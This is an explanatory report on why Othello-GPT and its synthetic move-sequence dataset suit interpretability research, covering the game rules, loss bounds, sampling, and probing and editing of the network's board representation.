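# Why a small-vocabulary synthetic board-game dataset is useful for studying emergent structure in sequence models

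## Othello, move sequences and the networks trained on them

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It learned from 20 million computer-generated games, each a list of the squares where the players put their discs, and the dataset uses only 60 different symbols. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) presented the network and the dataset in *Emergent World Representations*. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, have worked with both ever since, largely because a short program produces the data. They can check what they find inside the network against that program, whereas nobody can write down the process that produces English prose.

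### The game

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on a board with eight columns (A to H) and eight rows (1 to 8). They share 64 discs, each black on one face and white on the other. Four discs start in the middle. In Li and colleagues' layout, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. The official diagram is the mirror image, which changes only the names of the squares.

Black moves first. A player may place a disc on an empty square only if it outflanks at least one opposing disc, meaning that the new disc and another of the same colour enclose an unbroken run of opposing discs along a row, column or diagonal. All the enclosed discs, in every direction, then flip at once. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a run cannot reach past a disc of the player's own colour, and a disc enclosed only because other discs have flipped stays as it is.

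Black can open with C5, D6, E3 or F4. Suppose Black plays E3. The white disc on E4 is now between black discs on E3 and E5, so it turns black. White can reply with D3, F3 or F5. If White plays D3, the black disc on D4 is between White's new disc and its only other disc, on D5, so it turns white. If Black then plays C5, D5 and D4 both turn black, because D5 is between C5 and E5, and D4 is on the diagonal between C5 and E3. D4 has changed from black to white and back to black within three moves, although neither player has placed a disc there.

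A player must move if they have a legal move and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, usually because the board is full but sometimes earlier, and the player with more discs of their color wins.

### From a game to a sequence

Players record a game by naming the squares in order, so the opening above becomes E3, D3, C5. Each name is a token, one item of the sequence that a model reads and predicts, and the set of all tokens is the model's vocabulary. The four central squares are full from the start and no square can receive a second disc, so the vocabulary has 60 tokens and a sequence has at most 60 moves. Li and colleagues number the squares, so that A4 is the 4th word of the vocabulary and H6 the 58th. These numbers are only labels and don't indicate that C4 is next to B4.

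The tokens in a move list do not record the colour of each disc or which discs are flipped. The vocabulary also has no symbol for a pass, so when a player forfeits a turn, the sequence continues with the next disc placed, and a reader has to work out from the position whose disc it was. The data never includes the board state, meaning the content of every square (empty, black or white) after a given sequence of moves.

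*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), a study of networks trained on several variants of Othello, describes a game as a triple (*B*₀, *V*, *U*). *B*₀ is the starting board, *V* gives the set of legal moves for a board, and *U* gives the next board after a move. To generate a training game, a program starts from *B*₀, computes the legal moves with *V*, picks one at random, updates the board with *U*, and repeats until neither player can move. It then saves the moves and discards the boards. Li and colleagues call such random-play data "synthetic".

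Accounts of the random choice differ slightly. Li and colleagues say they sampled leaves uniformly from the game tree, which contains all possible games and in which each leaf is a finished game. Nanda (2023), who worked with their released data and code, says in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that each move was drawn uniformly from the legal moves at that turn. The procedures differ because sampling finished games uniformly would favour moves that leave many continuations open. Nanda's description fits an appendix in which Li and colleagues compare the network's output with a uniform distribution over the legal moves, and Chawla and colleagues also assume a uniform draw at each turn.

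### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given a context. Othello-GPT predicts squares instead of words. Given the opening move E3, it returns 60 probabilities that add up to 1. A perfect prediction would put one third each on D3, F3 and F5.

Training compares these probabilities with the move actually made in the dataset's game. The cross-entropy loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to that move. The formula has no term for legality or for the board. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 60 squares has a loss of −ln(1/60), about 4.09, while one that gives the move a probability of a third has a loss of about 1.10. After each batch of games, gradient descent shifts every weight a little in the direction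 that lowers the average loss. Since the program picks among legal moves at random, a network achieves the lowest average loss by dividing its probability equally among them.

### Inside the transformer

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the kind of network large language models use. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer's parts fit together, and we can use the move sequence E3, D3, C5 to follow them.

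The network first uses an embedding table to turn each token into a vector, which in Othello-GPT is a list of 512 numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. The vector at each position then passes through the network as the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

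Othello-GPT has eight layers, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part of each layer has eight heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, averages their vectors using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream. At the position of C5, for instance, a head could fetch from the first position the information that a disc landed on E3, which matters for the diagonal through D4. A mask blocks all later positions, because otherwise the network could copy the next move instead of predicting it.

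The MLP part works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a nonlinear function that lets large positive values through and suppresses negative ones. The neuron then adds its own vector to the stream, scaled by the result. A neuron could respond when F4 is empty and E4 holds an opposing disc, if the stream already carries both facts. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which for Othello-GPT means 2,048 per layer. With those proportions, the eight layers contain about 25 million weights.

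After the last layer, the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into 60 scores, called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. It can predict the next token only from the present one. After E3, D3, C5, its prediction would depend only on C5, and at best it would match how often each square follows C5 in the dataset.

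### Surface correlations or a model of the process

Researchers disagree about how much an eight-layer network learns about the game from move sequences. Some argue that training on sequences yields only "surface statistics", which Li and colleagues explain as a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process behind the data. In Othello, these might include which openings are common, or that the names of corner squares tend to appear late in the sequence. Alternatively, the network may represent the process itself by keeping something equivalent to a board, updating it with every move, and using it to make predictions. The difference matters in practice because correlations that hold in the training data may fail on other kinds of data.

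Kenneth Li's essay in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, illustrates its question with a parable. Two friends play Othello and call out their moves. A crow outside the window cannot see the board, but after many visits it starts calling out moves of its own, nearly all of them legal. Listening to the crow is not enough to determine how it does this. The owner of the house then finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. When someone rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. In experiments on Othello-GPT, researchers look for a similar representation of the board inside the network.

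The two accounts may be compatible. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. His scale runs from systems that only store their training examples to systems whose internal models capture the target's structure compactly and predict well under many conditions. He expects most real systems to fall in between.

The richer possibility is called a "world model", a term with more than one meaning. Chawla and colleagues use it to mean an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the generating process, which for Othello is the board. This definition does not require the ability to plan or simulate future moves. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell (2025) argues that a world model should also be abstract and efficient to use. She doubts that a representation would qualify if it were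 tied to this exact version of the game and could not be adapted to, say, a ten-by-ten board. This report uses Chawla and colleagues' definition from here on because an experiment can test it directly. Whether Othello-GPT also meets Mitchell's standard depends on how it computes the board.

"Emergent structure" here means internal organisation that a network develops in training although neither its inputs nor its training objective specifies it. A representation of the board in Othello-GPT would count, because the inputs are square names and the objective is only to predict the next one. "Emergent" is better known in another sense. According to *Emergence* (2025), Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models emergent in 2022 if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. That definition does not apply to a single network of fixed size, and emergent structure in our sense need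 not appear suddenly. The meaning in complexity science is closer to ours. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes it as the appearance of higher-level properties that a theory with fewer variables can capture. A board representation inside Othello-GPT would come close to this, with 64 squares of three possible contents each in place of 512 continuous numbers.

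### From chess to Othello

The idea of using a board game to study sequence models came from work on chess. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) wanted to measure how well a language model keeps track of the situation a text describes. They found natural language too complicated for exact measurement, so they used chess, where the exact position is always available. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on up to 200,000 recorded games, with a vocabulary of 77 tokens: the 64 squares, ten symbols for pieces and three special markers. Their notation uses two tokens for a move, the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches.

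With that notation, Toshniwal and colleagues could test the network without looking inside it. They gave it the beginning of a game and the first half of the next move, such as F1, where a white bishop stood. If the network continued with a square that a bishop could not reach, it had apparently lost track of which piece was on F1; if it continued with G2, where White had a pawn, it had failed to account for the pawn. The top prediction was legal 74.0% of the time after training on 15,000 games and 97.7% after training on 200,000. The network was worse at listing all the legal squares. When the researchers took as many of its top predictions as there were legal squares, about 86% were legal. They attributed this to the training data, in which people had played sensible moves and left most legal ones unplayed.

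Li and colleagues used the same approach to examine something the chess study had not, the form of the representation inside the network. They chose Othello because its rules and board states are much simpler than those of chess, while its game tree is still far too large to memorise. All discs are alike, and a move fits in one token. Nanda nevertheless judges the board much harder to compute than in chess, since placing a single disc can change the colour of others far across the board. Othello is therefore convenient for this research because its rules can be written as a short program, but recovering the board from square names still requires substantial computation.

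Li and colleagues also gave the network as little help as they could. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, has the board structure and rules of its games built in and is trained to win. Othello-GPT started from random weights and received only sequences of tokens, with no reward for good play. Besides the 20 million training games, they generated 3,796,010 more for validation, and they trained a second version of the network on records of human championship games. Chawla and colleagues still use eight layers, eight heads per layer, 512 dimensions and 20 million games for each variant. Their networks take at most 59 tokens as input, because after a sixtieth move there is nothing left to predict.

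On the validation games, the move to which the trained Othello-GPT gave the highest probability was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing whole games could in principle explain this result, so Li and colleagues built another training set of 20 million games that left out every game opening with C5, a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on this set still had an error rate of only 0.02% on test sequences absent from its training data. Li and colleagues point out that some positions in those sequences may have come up in training through a different order of moves, but the network receives moves, not positions, so it could not simply have looked them up. The result therefore rules out recall of stored sequences, but not a large stock of correlations that happen to carry over to new games. To test for those, Li and colleagues had to examine the network's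 internal activations, from which they found they could read the state of the board.

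## What fixed rules and sixty tokens make it possible to calculate

Anyone with the program that generates the games can calculate what a perfect network would predict after any sequence of moves, without training a network. The calculation gives the lowest loss any network could reach, so it shows how far a trained one falls short. It also helps test whether Othello-GPT could have just stored its training games.

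### Boards, legal moves and updates

In Chawla and colleagues' notation, a game starts from the board *B*₀. After move *m*ₜ, the update rule *U* gives the board *B*ₜ = *U*(*m*ₜ, *B*ₜ₋₁). The validation rule *V* then gives the legal next moves, *V*(*B*ₜ). We can write *K* for the number of these moves.

A working program also has to track whose turn it is. If it were Black's turn again after the opening E3, the legal moves would be C5, C6 and D6 instead of White's three replies. Chawla and colleagues count a pass as a move, so their move set has 65 items (64 squares and the pass) and the turn changes with every token. Li and colleagues' sequences leave passes out, so Black does not always make the odd-numbered moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, a study of how Othello-GPT follows and breaks the rules, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) therefore replay every game through Li and colleagues' board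 code to track the turn.

*V* and *U* involve no chance, so the rules and a list of moves are enough to label every board in a game, even one between human champions. The only random step is the choice among the legal moves, so calculating the ideal prediction also requires knowing how the player or program chooses.

### The lowest possible loss

Suppose a position has *K* legal moves and the program picks each with probability 1/*K*. If a network assigns them probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, its expected loss is the average of −ln *q* over these moves. This average is smallest when the product of the *q*s is largest. The *q*s cannot add up to more than 1, and numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The best prediction is therefore 1/*K* for every legal move and zero for everything else, which gives an expected loss of ln *K*. A larger network could not do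 better, because the remaining loss comes from the program's random choice.

Black has four possible opening moves, so the lowest possible loss on the first move is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). White always has three replies, which gives ln 3, or 1.10 nats. From the third move on, the number of legal moves, *K*, depends on the game. After E3, Black has five moves if White replied D3 or F5 but only four if White replied F3, so the average of ln *K* is 1.54. Guessing uniformly among 60 squares gives a loss of ln 60, or 4.09 nats, on every move. Othello-GPT receives the first move as input, so its predictions start with White's reply.

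Later in the game, *K* varies much more. *othello eval chat*, a set of Othello positions on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, contains positions with 1 to 24 legal moves. The lowest possible loss is zero when there is only one legal move and 3.18 nats when there are 24.

A perfect predictor's average loss over a whole game can be calculated from figures in *An estimation method for game complexity* (Yong and Yong, 2019), which estimates how many different games of Othello exist. A computer plays random games and, for each one, multiplies together the numbers of legal moves at every turn. The average of these products over many games estimates the total number of games. For one random game printed in the paper, the product is 2.49 × 10⁵⁴. Its logarithm is the sum of ln *K* over the game, about 125.3 nats, or 2.09 nats for each of 60 moves. A perfect predictor would have that loss per move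 on this game, the same as if it faced about eight equally likely moves at every turn.

Yong and Yong estimate the total at about 6.47 × 10⁵⁴ games, based on 24 runs of two million random games each. The natural logarithm of this number is 126.2. An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so the lowest possible loss for random play is at most 126.2 nats per game, or 2.10 nats per move in a 60-move game.

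A loss of 2.1 means that the network typically gives the move actually played a probability of about one in eight. That is close to the best possible here, but without this calculation it could look like a poor result. Nobody knows the corresponding minimum for English text, so nobody can say exactly how much of a language model's loss more training could remove.

### Two ways to draw a random game

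The 1/*K* result holds only if the program draws each move uniformly from the legal ones. Li and colleagues describe sampling leaves uniformly from the game tree, which, taken literally, is a different procedure. Suppose every game ended after three moves. Fourteen games would begin with E3: five in which White replies D3, four with F3 and five with F5. Sampling uniformly from these 14 games would produce D3 and F5 in 36% of cases each and F3 in 29%, whereas drawing move by move would produce each reply in a third of cases.

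In full-length games, the two sampling methods can give the same game very different probabilities. A program that draws move by move produces a given game with probability 1 divided by the product of its *K*s, a distribution that Yong and Yong call "far from uniform". The shortest game in *othello eval chat* has 15 moves. Even if each had been chosen from 24 legal moves, random play would produce that game about once in 5 × 10²⁰ attempts. Uniform leaf sampling would produce it, like any other game, once in 6 × 10⁵⁴ attempts. Yong and Yong estimate that the average length over all leaves is 60.00 moves, so short games would almost never appear in a leaf sample.

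Leaf sampling would also change the ideal prediction, because a network would have to weight each legal move by the number of finished games that could follow it. Nobody can count those games exactly for most positions. A program would need the same counts to sample leaves uniformly, so Li and colleagues' phrase is probably a loose description of ordinary random play.

Cao and colleagues grouped 990,623 random games from a released corpus by their first five moves and checked whether the legal sixth moves were equally frequent. Among groups of at least 400 games, none departed from equal frequencies at a significance level of 0.001. A different team from Li and colleagues released this corpus, so the test bears only indirectly on Li and colleagues' 20 million games, and groups of a few hundred games may be too small to detect slight deviations. Still, the result agrees with Nanda's account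 of the original data, and 1/*K* is the right standard if that account is correct.

### How close trained networks come

A network's raw loss doesn't allow fair comparisons between positions. A loss of 2.0 nats is nearly perfect where there are seven legal moves and terrible where there is only one. Chawla and colleagues therefore report a normalised score,

α = 1 − *D*(*P*‖*Q*) / *D*(*P*‖*R*).

*P* is the ideal prediction, *Q* is the network's prediction and *R* gives all 65 moves equal probability. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(*P*/*Q*) over moves drawn from *P*. In random play, *D*(*P*‖*Q*) equals the network's expected loss minus the unavoidable loss of ln *K*, and *D*(*P*‖*R*) equals ln 65 − ln *K*. A perfect network scores 1, uniform guessing scores 0, and a network that puts nearly all its probability on illegal moves can score below 0.

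Suppose, for example, that after E3 a network gives each of White's three legal replies a probability of 0.30 and puts the remaining 0.10 on illegal squares. Its excess loss is ln(0.333/0.30), or 0.105 nats. Blind guessing has an excess loss of ln(65/3), or 3.08 nats, so α is about 0.966. α can therefore look high even when a network gives illegal squares a noticeable amount of probability.

Chawla and colleagues' network for standard Othello scored 0.995. Their networks for single variants scored between 0.988 and 0.997, and the lowest score for a network trained on a mixture of two games was 0.983. In a position with eight legal moves, 0.995 corresponds to an excess loss of about 0.01 nats. The network can then put at most about 1% of its probability on illegal moves, and less if it divides the rest unevenly among the legal ones.

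Li and colleagues' error rate of 0.01% is a more lenient measure because it checks only the most probable move. At 59 predictions per game, it amounts to one illegal first choice in about 170 games. But a network could achieve this by predicting one legal move in each position and missing the other seven. Toshniwal and colleagues' stricter test for chess would detect this because it checks the *K* highest-ranked predictions. By the same measure, a network in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a UCLA thesis, was 99.62% accurate on a six-by-six Othello board.

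In a harder test, Cao and colleagues gave Othello-GPT a random legal opening and let it generate the other 58 moves, sampling each from its predicted probabilities. Of 1,000 games, 885 were legal throughout. The other 115 contained at least one illegal move, which implies an error rate of roughly 0.2% per move, about 20 times the rate when the network's most probable move is chosen. The network assigns small probabilities to illegal squares, which rarely affect its most probable move but add up over 58 random draws. The 7.1% illegal probability that Cao and colleagues report for the end of the game is also cumulative and doesn't refer to the last move alone.

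### Why stored games cannot explain the results

The size of the game tree already makes storage implausible. Twenty million training games are about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ of Yong and Yong's total, so a new random game will almost certainly not be among them. *Othello is Solved* (2023) gives a rougher figure of 10⁵⁸ games, based on ten options at each of 58 moves. The argument about storage holds under either estimate.

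A network could easily memorize what follows the opening moves, because there are only 56 legal sequences of three moves and each occurs about 357,000 times on average in the training data. The number of legal sequences grows so fast that by about the tenth move it exceeds the number of training games. So for most of a test game, the network has to predict the next move after a sequence that was not in its training data.

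Li and colleagues ruled out even early repetitions between training and test games by leaving every game that opens with C5 out of the training data. The four opening moves are equivalent under the symmetries of the board, so this removed exactly a quarter of the game tree, yet the rate at which the model's top-ranked move was illegal rose only from 0.01% to 0.02%.

Different orders of moves can lead to the same board after only three moves. In the sequence C5, C6, D6, Black's C5 turns the disc on D5 black, White's C6 turns it white, and Black's D6 turns it black again. If Black plays D6 first and C5 third, the same disc flips three times and the final board is identical. Only the second sequence can occur in the reduced training set. *Othello is Solved* estimates that there are about 10²⁸ possible positions, far fewer than there are games, so enormous numbers of games must share boards.

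How much this weakens the experiment depends on what a network would need to benefit. It can apply what it learned from D6, C6, C5 to C5, C6, D6 only if it treats the two sequences alike. A full representation of the board would let it do that, but so would a cruder summary that records which squares each player has chosen and ignores their order. We can't tell from the low error rate which of these the network uses.

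### What the vocabulary contributes and what the rules contribute

Fixed rules let researchers calculate the lowest possible loss exactly, and a small vocabulary lets them read through all the network's outputs by eye. A dataset can have one of these properties without the other. DNA has a vocabulary of only four letters, but nobody can write down the process that produced a genome, so the lowest possible loss can't be calculated exactly. If a program generated sentences from a fixed artificial grammar with 50,000 words, the lowest possible loss would be as exact as in Othello, but the network would have too many outputs for anyone to read.

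With only 60 tokens, a researcher can draw all of Othello-GPT's probabilities on a picture of the board and see at once which legal moves it has missed. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, assigns a probability to each of 50,257 tokens at every step, and people usually look only at the top few. A table of how often each token follows another has 3,600 entries for Othello and about 2.5 billion for GPT-2. On a six-by-six board, the vocabulary shrinks to 32 tokens and a game lasts at most 32 moves.

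Each Othello token also stands for one complete move, whereas GPT-2 may split a word into several tokens or use different tokens for the same word with and without a space in front. In the chess networks studied in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), a move takes two or three tokens, so a researcher has to combine several predictions to get the probability of one move.

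A small vocabulary also saves some computation. The table that turns tokens into vectors has about 31,000 numbers in Othello-GPT and 38.6 million in the smallest GPT-2, which is more than the total number of weights in Othello-GPT. The instructions for Li and colleagues' code, reproduced in the repository *othello gpt probing*, specify eight graphics processors with up to about 12 gigabytes of memory in use on each. That is modest for a language model, though more because the games are short and the network has few layers than because the vocabulary is small. Even so, limited computing resources led Chawla and colleagues to train each network only once, with 250 passes through each set of 20 million games.

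The rules determine the exact state of the board after every move. Chawla and colleagues' released data includes a picture of the board for each move of each game, or 1.2 billion boards per variant. The networks never receive these boards, but researchers can compare them with what they find inside the networks. The program can produce other labels just as exactly. For any position, Cao and colleagues can sort all 60 squares into legal moves, occupied squares, squares where a disc would enclose nothing, and squares where only the opponent could legally play.

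The fixed rules also make it possible to calculate which parts of the board are irrelevant to the next move. After E3, for example, White has the same three replies whether the corner A1 is black, white or empty. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) uses this property to define features that a network does not need for its next prediction, and then investigates why training produces them anyway. Such features would be hard to list for English text.

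The program also removes any limit on the amount of data. Toshniwal and colleagues had to rely on recorded chess games, while anyone with Chawla and colleagues' code can generate more Othello games with a single command. Exact expectations also let researchers check the data. In the corpus of 990,623 games, Cao and colleagues found that only 10.78% opened with E6, although symmetry requires 25%. Whoever prepared the file had sorted the games alphabetically and cut it off at 45 megabytes, losing many of the games that began with E6. A similar gap in an English text corpus could go unnoticed, because no one can calculate how often a sentence should occur.

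Known rules can also supply the training target. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* compares ordinary next-token training, where the target is the recorded move, with training where the target is a uniform distribution over all legal moves. For random play, both methods have the same ideal prediction, because each of the *K* legal moves is recorded with probability 1/*K*. The ideal predictions differ for games between people, because legal moves that no sensible player would make are missing from the records, just as illegal moves are. Ordinary training therefore does little to teach a network to distinguish the two.

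Finally, the rules let researchers change a game and know exactly what the change implies. Cao and colleagues took 3,923 games and replaced a single move in each, making up to eight altered versions per game. Two of the replacements were other legal moves, and the rest broke the rules in different ways. All versions of a game have the same tokens before and after the altered move, so any difference in the network's activations must come from that one token. They also selected pairs of legal moves from the same position, where one move flips a particular disc and the other doesn't. The program gives the correct colour of that disc after each move, and researchers can compare it with the colour they read from the network's activations.

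## Finding the board inside the network

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT represents the board by training small classifiers to read each square's content from the network's activations. They then edited those activations to see whether the predicted moves changed as the rules require.

### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a network's internal activations. To build one for the square D4, a researcher runs Othello-GPT on the first moves of a game and saves the residual stream at the last of these moves, after a chosen layer. This gives a vector *x* of 512 numbers. A program replays the same moves to find the true content of D4. From many pairs of vectors and contents, the probe learns to predict what D4 contains. The network's weights stay fixed, so training the probe cannot add anything to the network. Li and colleagues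 trained on 80% of their pairs and measured errors on the rest.

A linear probe computes

*p* = softmax(*Wx*).

The matrix *W* has three rows of 512 weights, one each for black, white and empty. The probe multiplies each row by *x*, number by number, and adds the products to get that row's score. Softmax then turns the three scores into probabilities. Each row is a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and its score measures how far *x* extends in that direction. With three directions for each of the 64 squares, the whole board needs 192. A linear probe only computes weighted sums, so it can succeed only if the stream already holds the answer in a simple form.

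On average, 47% of the squares are empty over a game, so a probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. The linear probes did better, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer. But the same kind of probe had an error rate of only 26.7% at the best layer of an untrained network with random weights, so training improved the linear readout by only about six percentage points. Random weights still preserve some information about which squares the moves named, and every named square is occupied.

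Li and colleagues next tried a probe with two layers:

*p* = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)).

Here *W*₂ produces a set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and *W*₁ combines the results into three scores. The ReLU step lets the probe respond to combinations of features that a linear probe cannot detect. The two-layer probe's error rate fell from 11.3% after the network's first layer to 1.7%, or about one square per board, after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the eighth. On the untrained network, its error rate was at least 25.4%, so the probe was not computing the board from the moves by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a nonlinear form.

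### Changing one disc

A probe may detect information that the network never uses. To find out whether Othello-GPT uses the board information, Li and colleagues ran interventions, in which they deliberately changed internal activations and checked whether the output changed as predicted.

For example, after the opening E3, D3, C5, White has a single disc, on D3, and can play D6, F3 or F5. D6 is legal because it encloses the black discs on D5 and D4. If D5 were white, D6 would enclose nothing, but White could play B5 and enclose C5. So if the network uses its representation of D5, changing that representation from black to white should make it predict B5 instead of D6, while still predicting F3 and F5.

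To make such a change, Li and colleagues reversed the procedure for training a probe. During training, gradient descent adjusts the probe's weights while the activations stay fixed. For an edit, it adjusts the activations while the probe's weights stay fixed:

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*.

*B*′ is the desired board, *L* is the cross-entropy between the probe's output and that board, and α sets the step size. For each of the 512 numbers, the derivative gives how the loss changes as that number increases. Repeating the step moves *x* to a point where the probe classifies D5 as white.

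A single edit often fails because attention heads in the next layer copy information from earlier moves, where the activations still reflect the original board. In one case, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and one layer later the probe showed its original colour again. They therefore edited the activations at the last move after layer 4, let the network compute the next layer, edited again, and continued through layer 8. Starting earlier was less effective, which they attribute to the early layers not yet representing the board reliably. Starting too late left the network too little computation to work out moves from the new board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) generalises from this case that one layer may be enough to read a world model, but controlling it may require changes at several.

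Li and colleagues scored each edit by comparing the *N* legal moves on the new board with the network's *N* most probable moves. The error count was the number of illegal moves among the network's top *N* plus the number of legal moves missing from them. In the D5 example, an unedited network that predicted D6, F3 and F5 would have two errors, because it included the illegal move D6 and omitted the legal move B5.

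They tested 1,000 edits leading to boards that can occur in legal play. The edits averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. The selection and the correct list both contain *N* moves, so each illegal move replaces a legal one, and any edit that fails has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves.

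Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, such as the board with a white disc on D5. The three moves could only have been played in the order E3, D3, C5, which leaves D5 black. On such boards, the average was 0.06 errors with the edits and 2.59 without them.

The test on unreachable boards is stricter because no training game contains them. A network might have learned which moves tend to follow each familiar kind of position, without applying any rule to individual squares. An edit toward a reachable board could then shift its activations from one familiar pattern to another and still produce the right moves. An unreachable board has no learned pattern, so the network has to combine the contents of separate squares much as the rules do. The result is therefore evidence against the network storing whole positions. The network could still be using many separate rules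 for particular lines, because each edit changed only one square and most of the lines on the edited board also occur in real games.

Li and colleagues also used edits to find out which squares matter for a given move, changing each square in turn and recording how much the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random play, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. When a move enclosed several discs in a line, only the disc next to the new one mattered. This fits the rules. In the example, if D4 turned white, D6 would still enclose D5 and remain legal.

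### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that Li and colleagues' network does represent the board linearly. Instead of training their probes to label discs black or white, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" (here called "theirs") if it belonged to the opponent.

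A disc's color label (black or white) and its label relative to the player to move ("mine" or "theirs") change at different times. In the opening E3, D3, C5, the disc on D4 turns from black to white and back. The player to move also alternates, so D4 is "theirs" after all three moves. The disc on E5 stays black, but it is "theirs" after E3, "mine" after D3 and "theirs" again after C5.

This matters for a linear probe because absolute colour is an exclusive-or of relative ownership and whose turn it is. Let *r* be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let *s* be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *r* and *s* are equal and white otherwise.

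A linear readout of these two quantities computes *ar* + *bs* + *k* and classifies the disc as black if the result is positive. When the disc is black, the two possible results are *a* + *b* + *k* and −*a* − *b* + *k*. Both must be positive, and their sum is 2*k*, so *k* must be positive. When the disc is white, the two possible results are *a* − *b* + *k* and −*a* + *b* + *k*. Both must be negative, and their sum is also 2*k*, so *k* must be negative. Since *k* can't be both, no choice of weights classifies all four cases correctly.

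We can also estimate how well a linear probe for black and white should do if the stream contains only *r* and *s*. If the four cases are equally common, neither *r* nor *s* alone gives any information about the colour, so the probe minimises its loss by ignoring both and giving black and white equal probability. It could still recognise the empty squares, about 47% of the total, and would get half of the remaining 53% right, for an accuracy of about 73.5%. Nanda and colleagues measured about 75% at most layers. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found 74.9% to 75.8% in a network they trained themselves. Li and colleagues' best linear result, 79.6%, is a few points higher, so their probe may have picked up additional cues.

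The two-layer probe doesn't have this limitation. One of its hidden units can compute ReLU(*r* + *s* − 1), which is 1 when *r* and *s* are both 1 and otherwise 0. Another can compute ReLU(−*r* − *s* − 1), which is 1 when both are −1 and otherwise 0. Their sum is 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one, so Li and colleagues' probe could have computed the colour from two quantities that the network represents linearly. Its success showed that the information was present, but not that the network stored it nonlinearly.

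Relative labels also suit the task because they let one rule cover both players. A move is legal if a line from an empty square passes through one or more of "their" discs and ends at one of "mine". With absolute colours, the network would need separate rules for Black and White. Many attention heads attend only to every other move, and so to one player's moves, which fits this account. Hazineh and colleagues found that almost all heads in the third and fourth layers of their network did this.

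With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues' linear probes were 90.9% accurate after the first layer and 99.6% accurate after the seventh. The seventh-layer probes got about one square wrong in every four boards, fewer than Li and colleagues' two-layer probe. Hazineh and colleagues reached 99.5% accuracy on their own network. Othello-GPT has a world model by the definition used here, because a researcher can reconstruct almost the entire board from its activations.

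### Editing by addition

A linear representation allows a much simpler edit. Nanda and colleagues took the probe's direction *w* for the desired content of a square and added a multiple of it to the residual stream at each layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*w*.

Adding the direction for "D5 is mine" would turn D5 white in the example, where White is to move. In 1,000 tests of changing a disc's colour, this method averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' gradient method. It gives stronger evidence than the gradient method about how the network stores the board, because gradient descent can alter all 512 numbers in any way that produces the desired probe output, including ways unrelated to the network's normal operation. Adding a vector only allows a choice of how far to move in one fixed direction.

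Nanda and colleagues found another direction that marks the discs flipped by the latest move. Subtracting it for one of those discs lowered the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486. The network therefore represents changes to the board as well as the board itself, but it cannot update the board move by move because its eight layers are too few for up to 60 successive updates.

Chawla and colleagues repeated the vector edits in networks trained on two variants of the game at once. A direction found with boards from one variant could edit boards from the second almost as well as the second variant's own direction, even where the two directions were only moderately similar. Two probes can therefore be rather different and still control the same part of the computation.

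If each square has its own direction, adding several vectors should change several squares at once. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tried this in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* and report near-zero errors even for combined edits. However, they searched for suitable edit strengths separately for each test case, so the result doesn't show how reliable a fixed strength would be.

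Lee and colleagues also examined how the 192 directions relate to each other. They trained a probe that learns one vector for each square and one for each possible content, then combines the two through a shared map. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with the 98,304 needed for separate linear directions. About 60% of nearest neighbours among the square vectors belonged to squares adjacent on the board, although the input tokens contain no information about adjacency.

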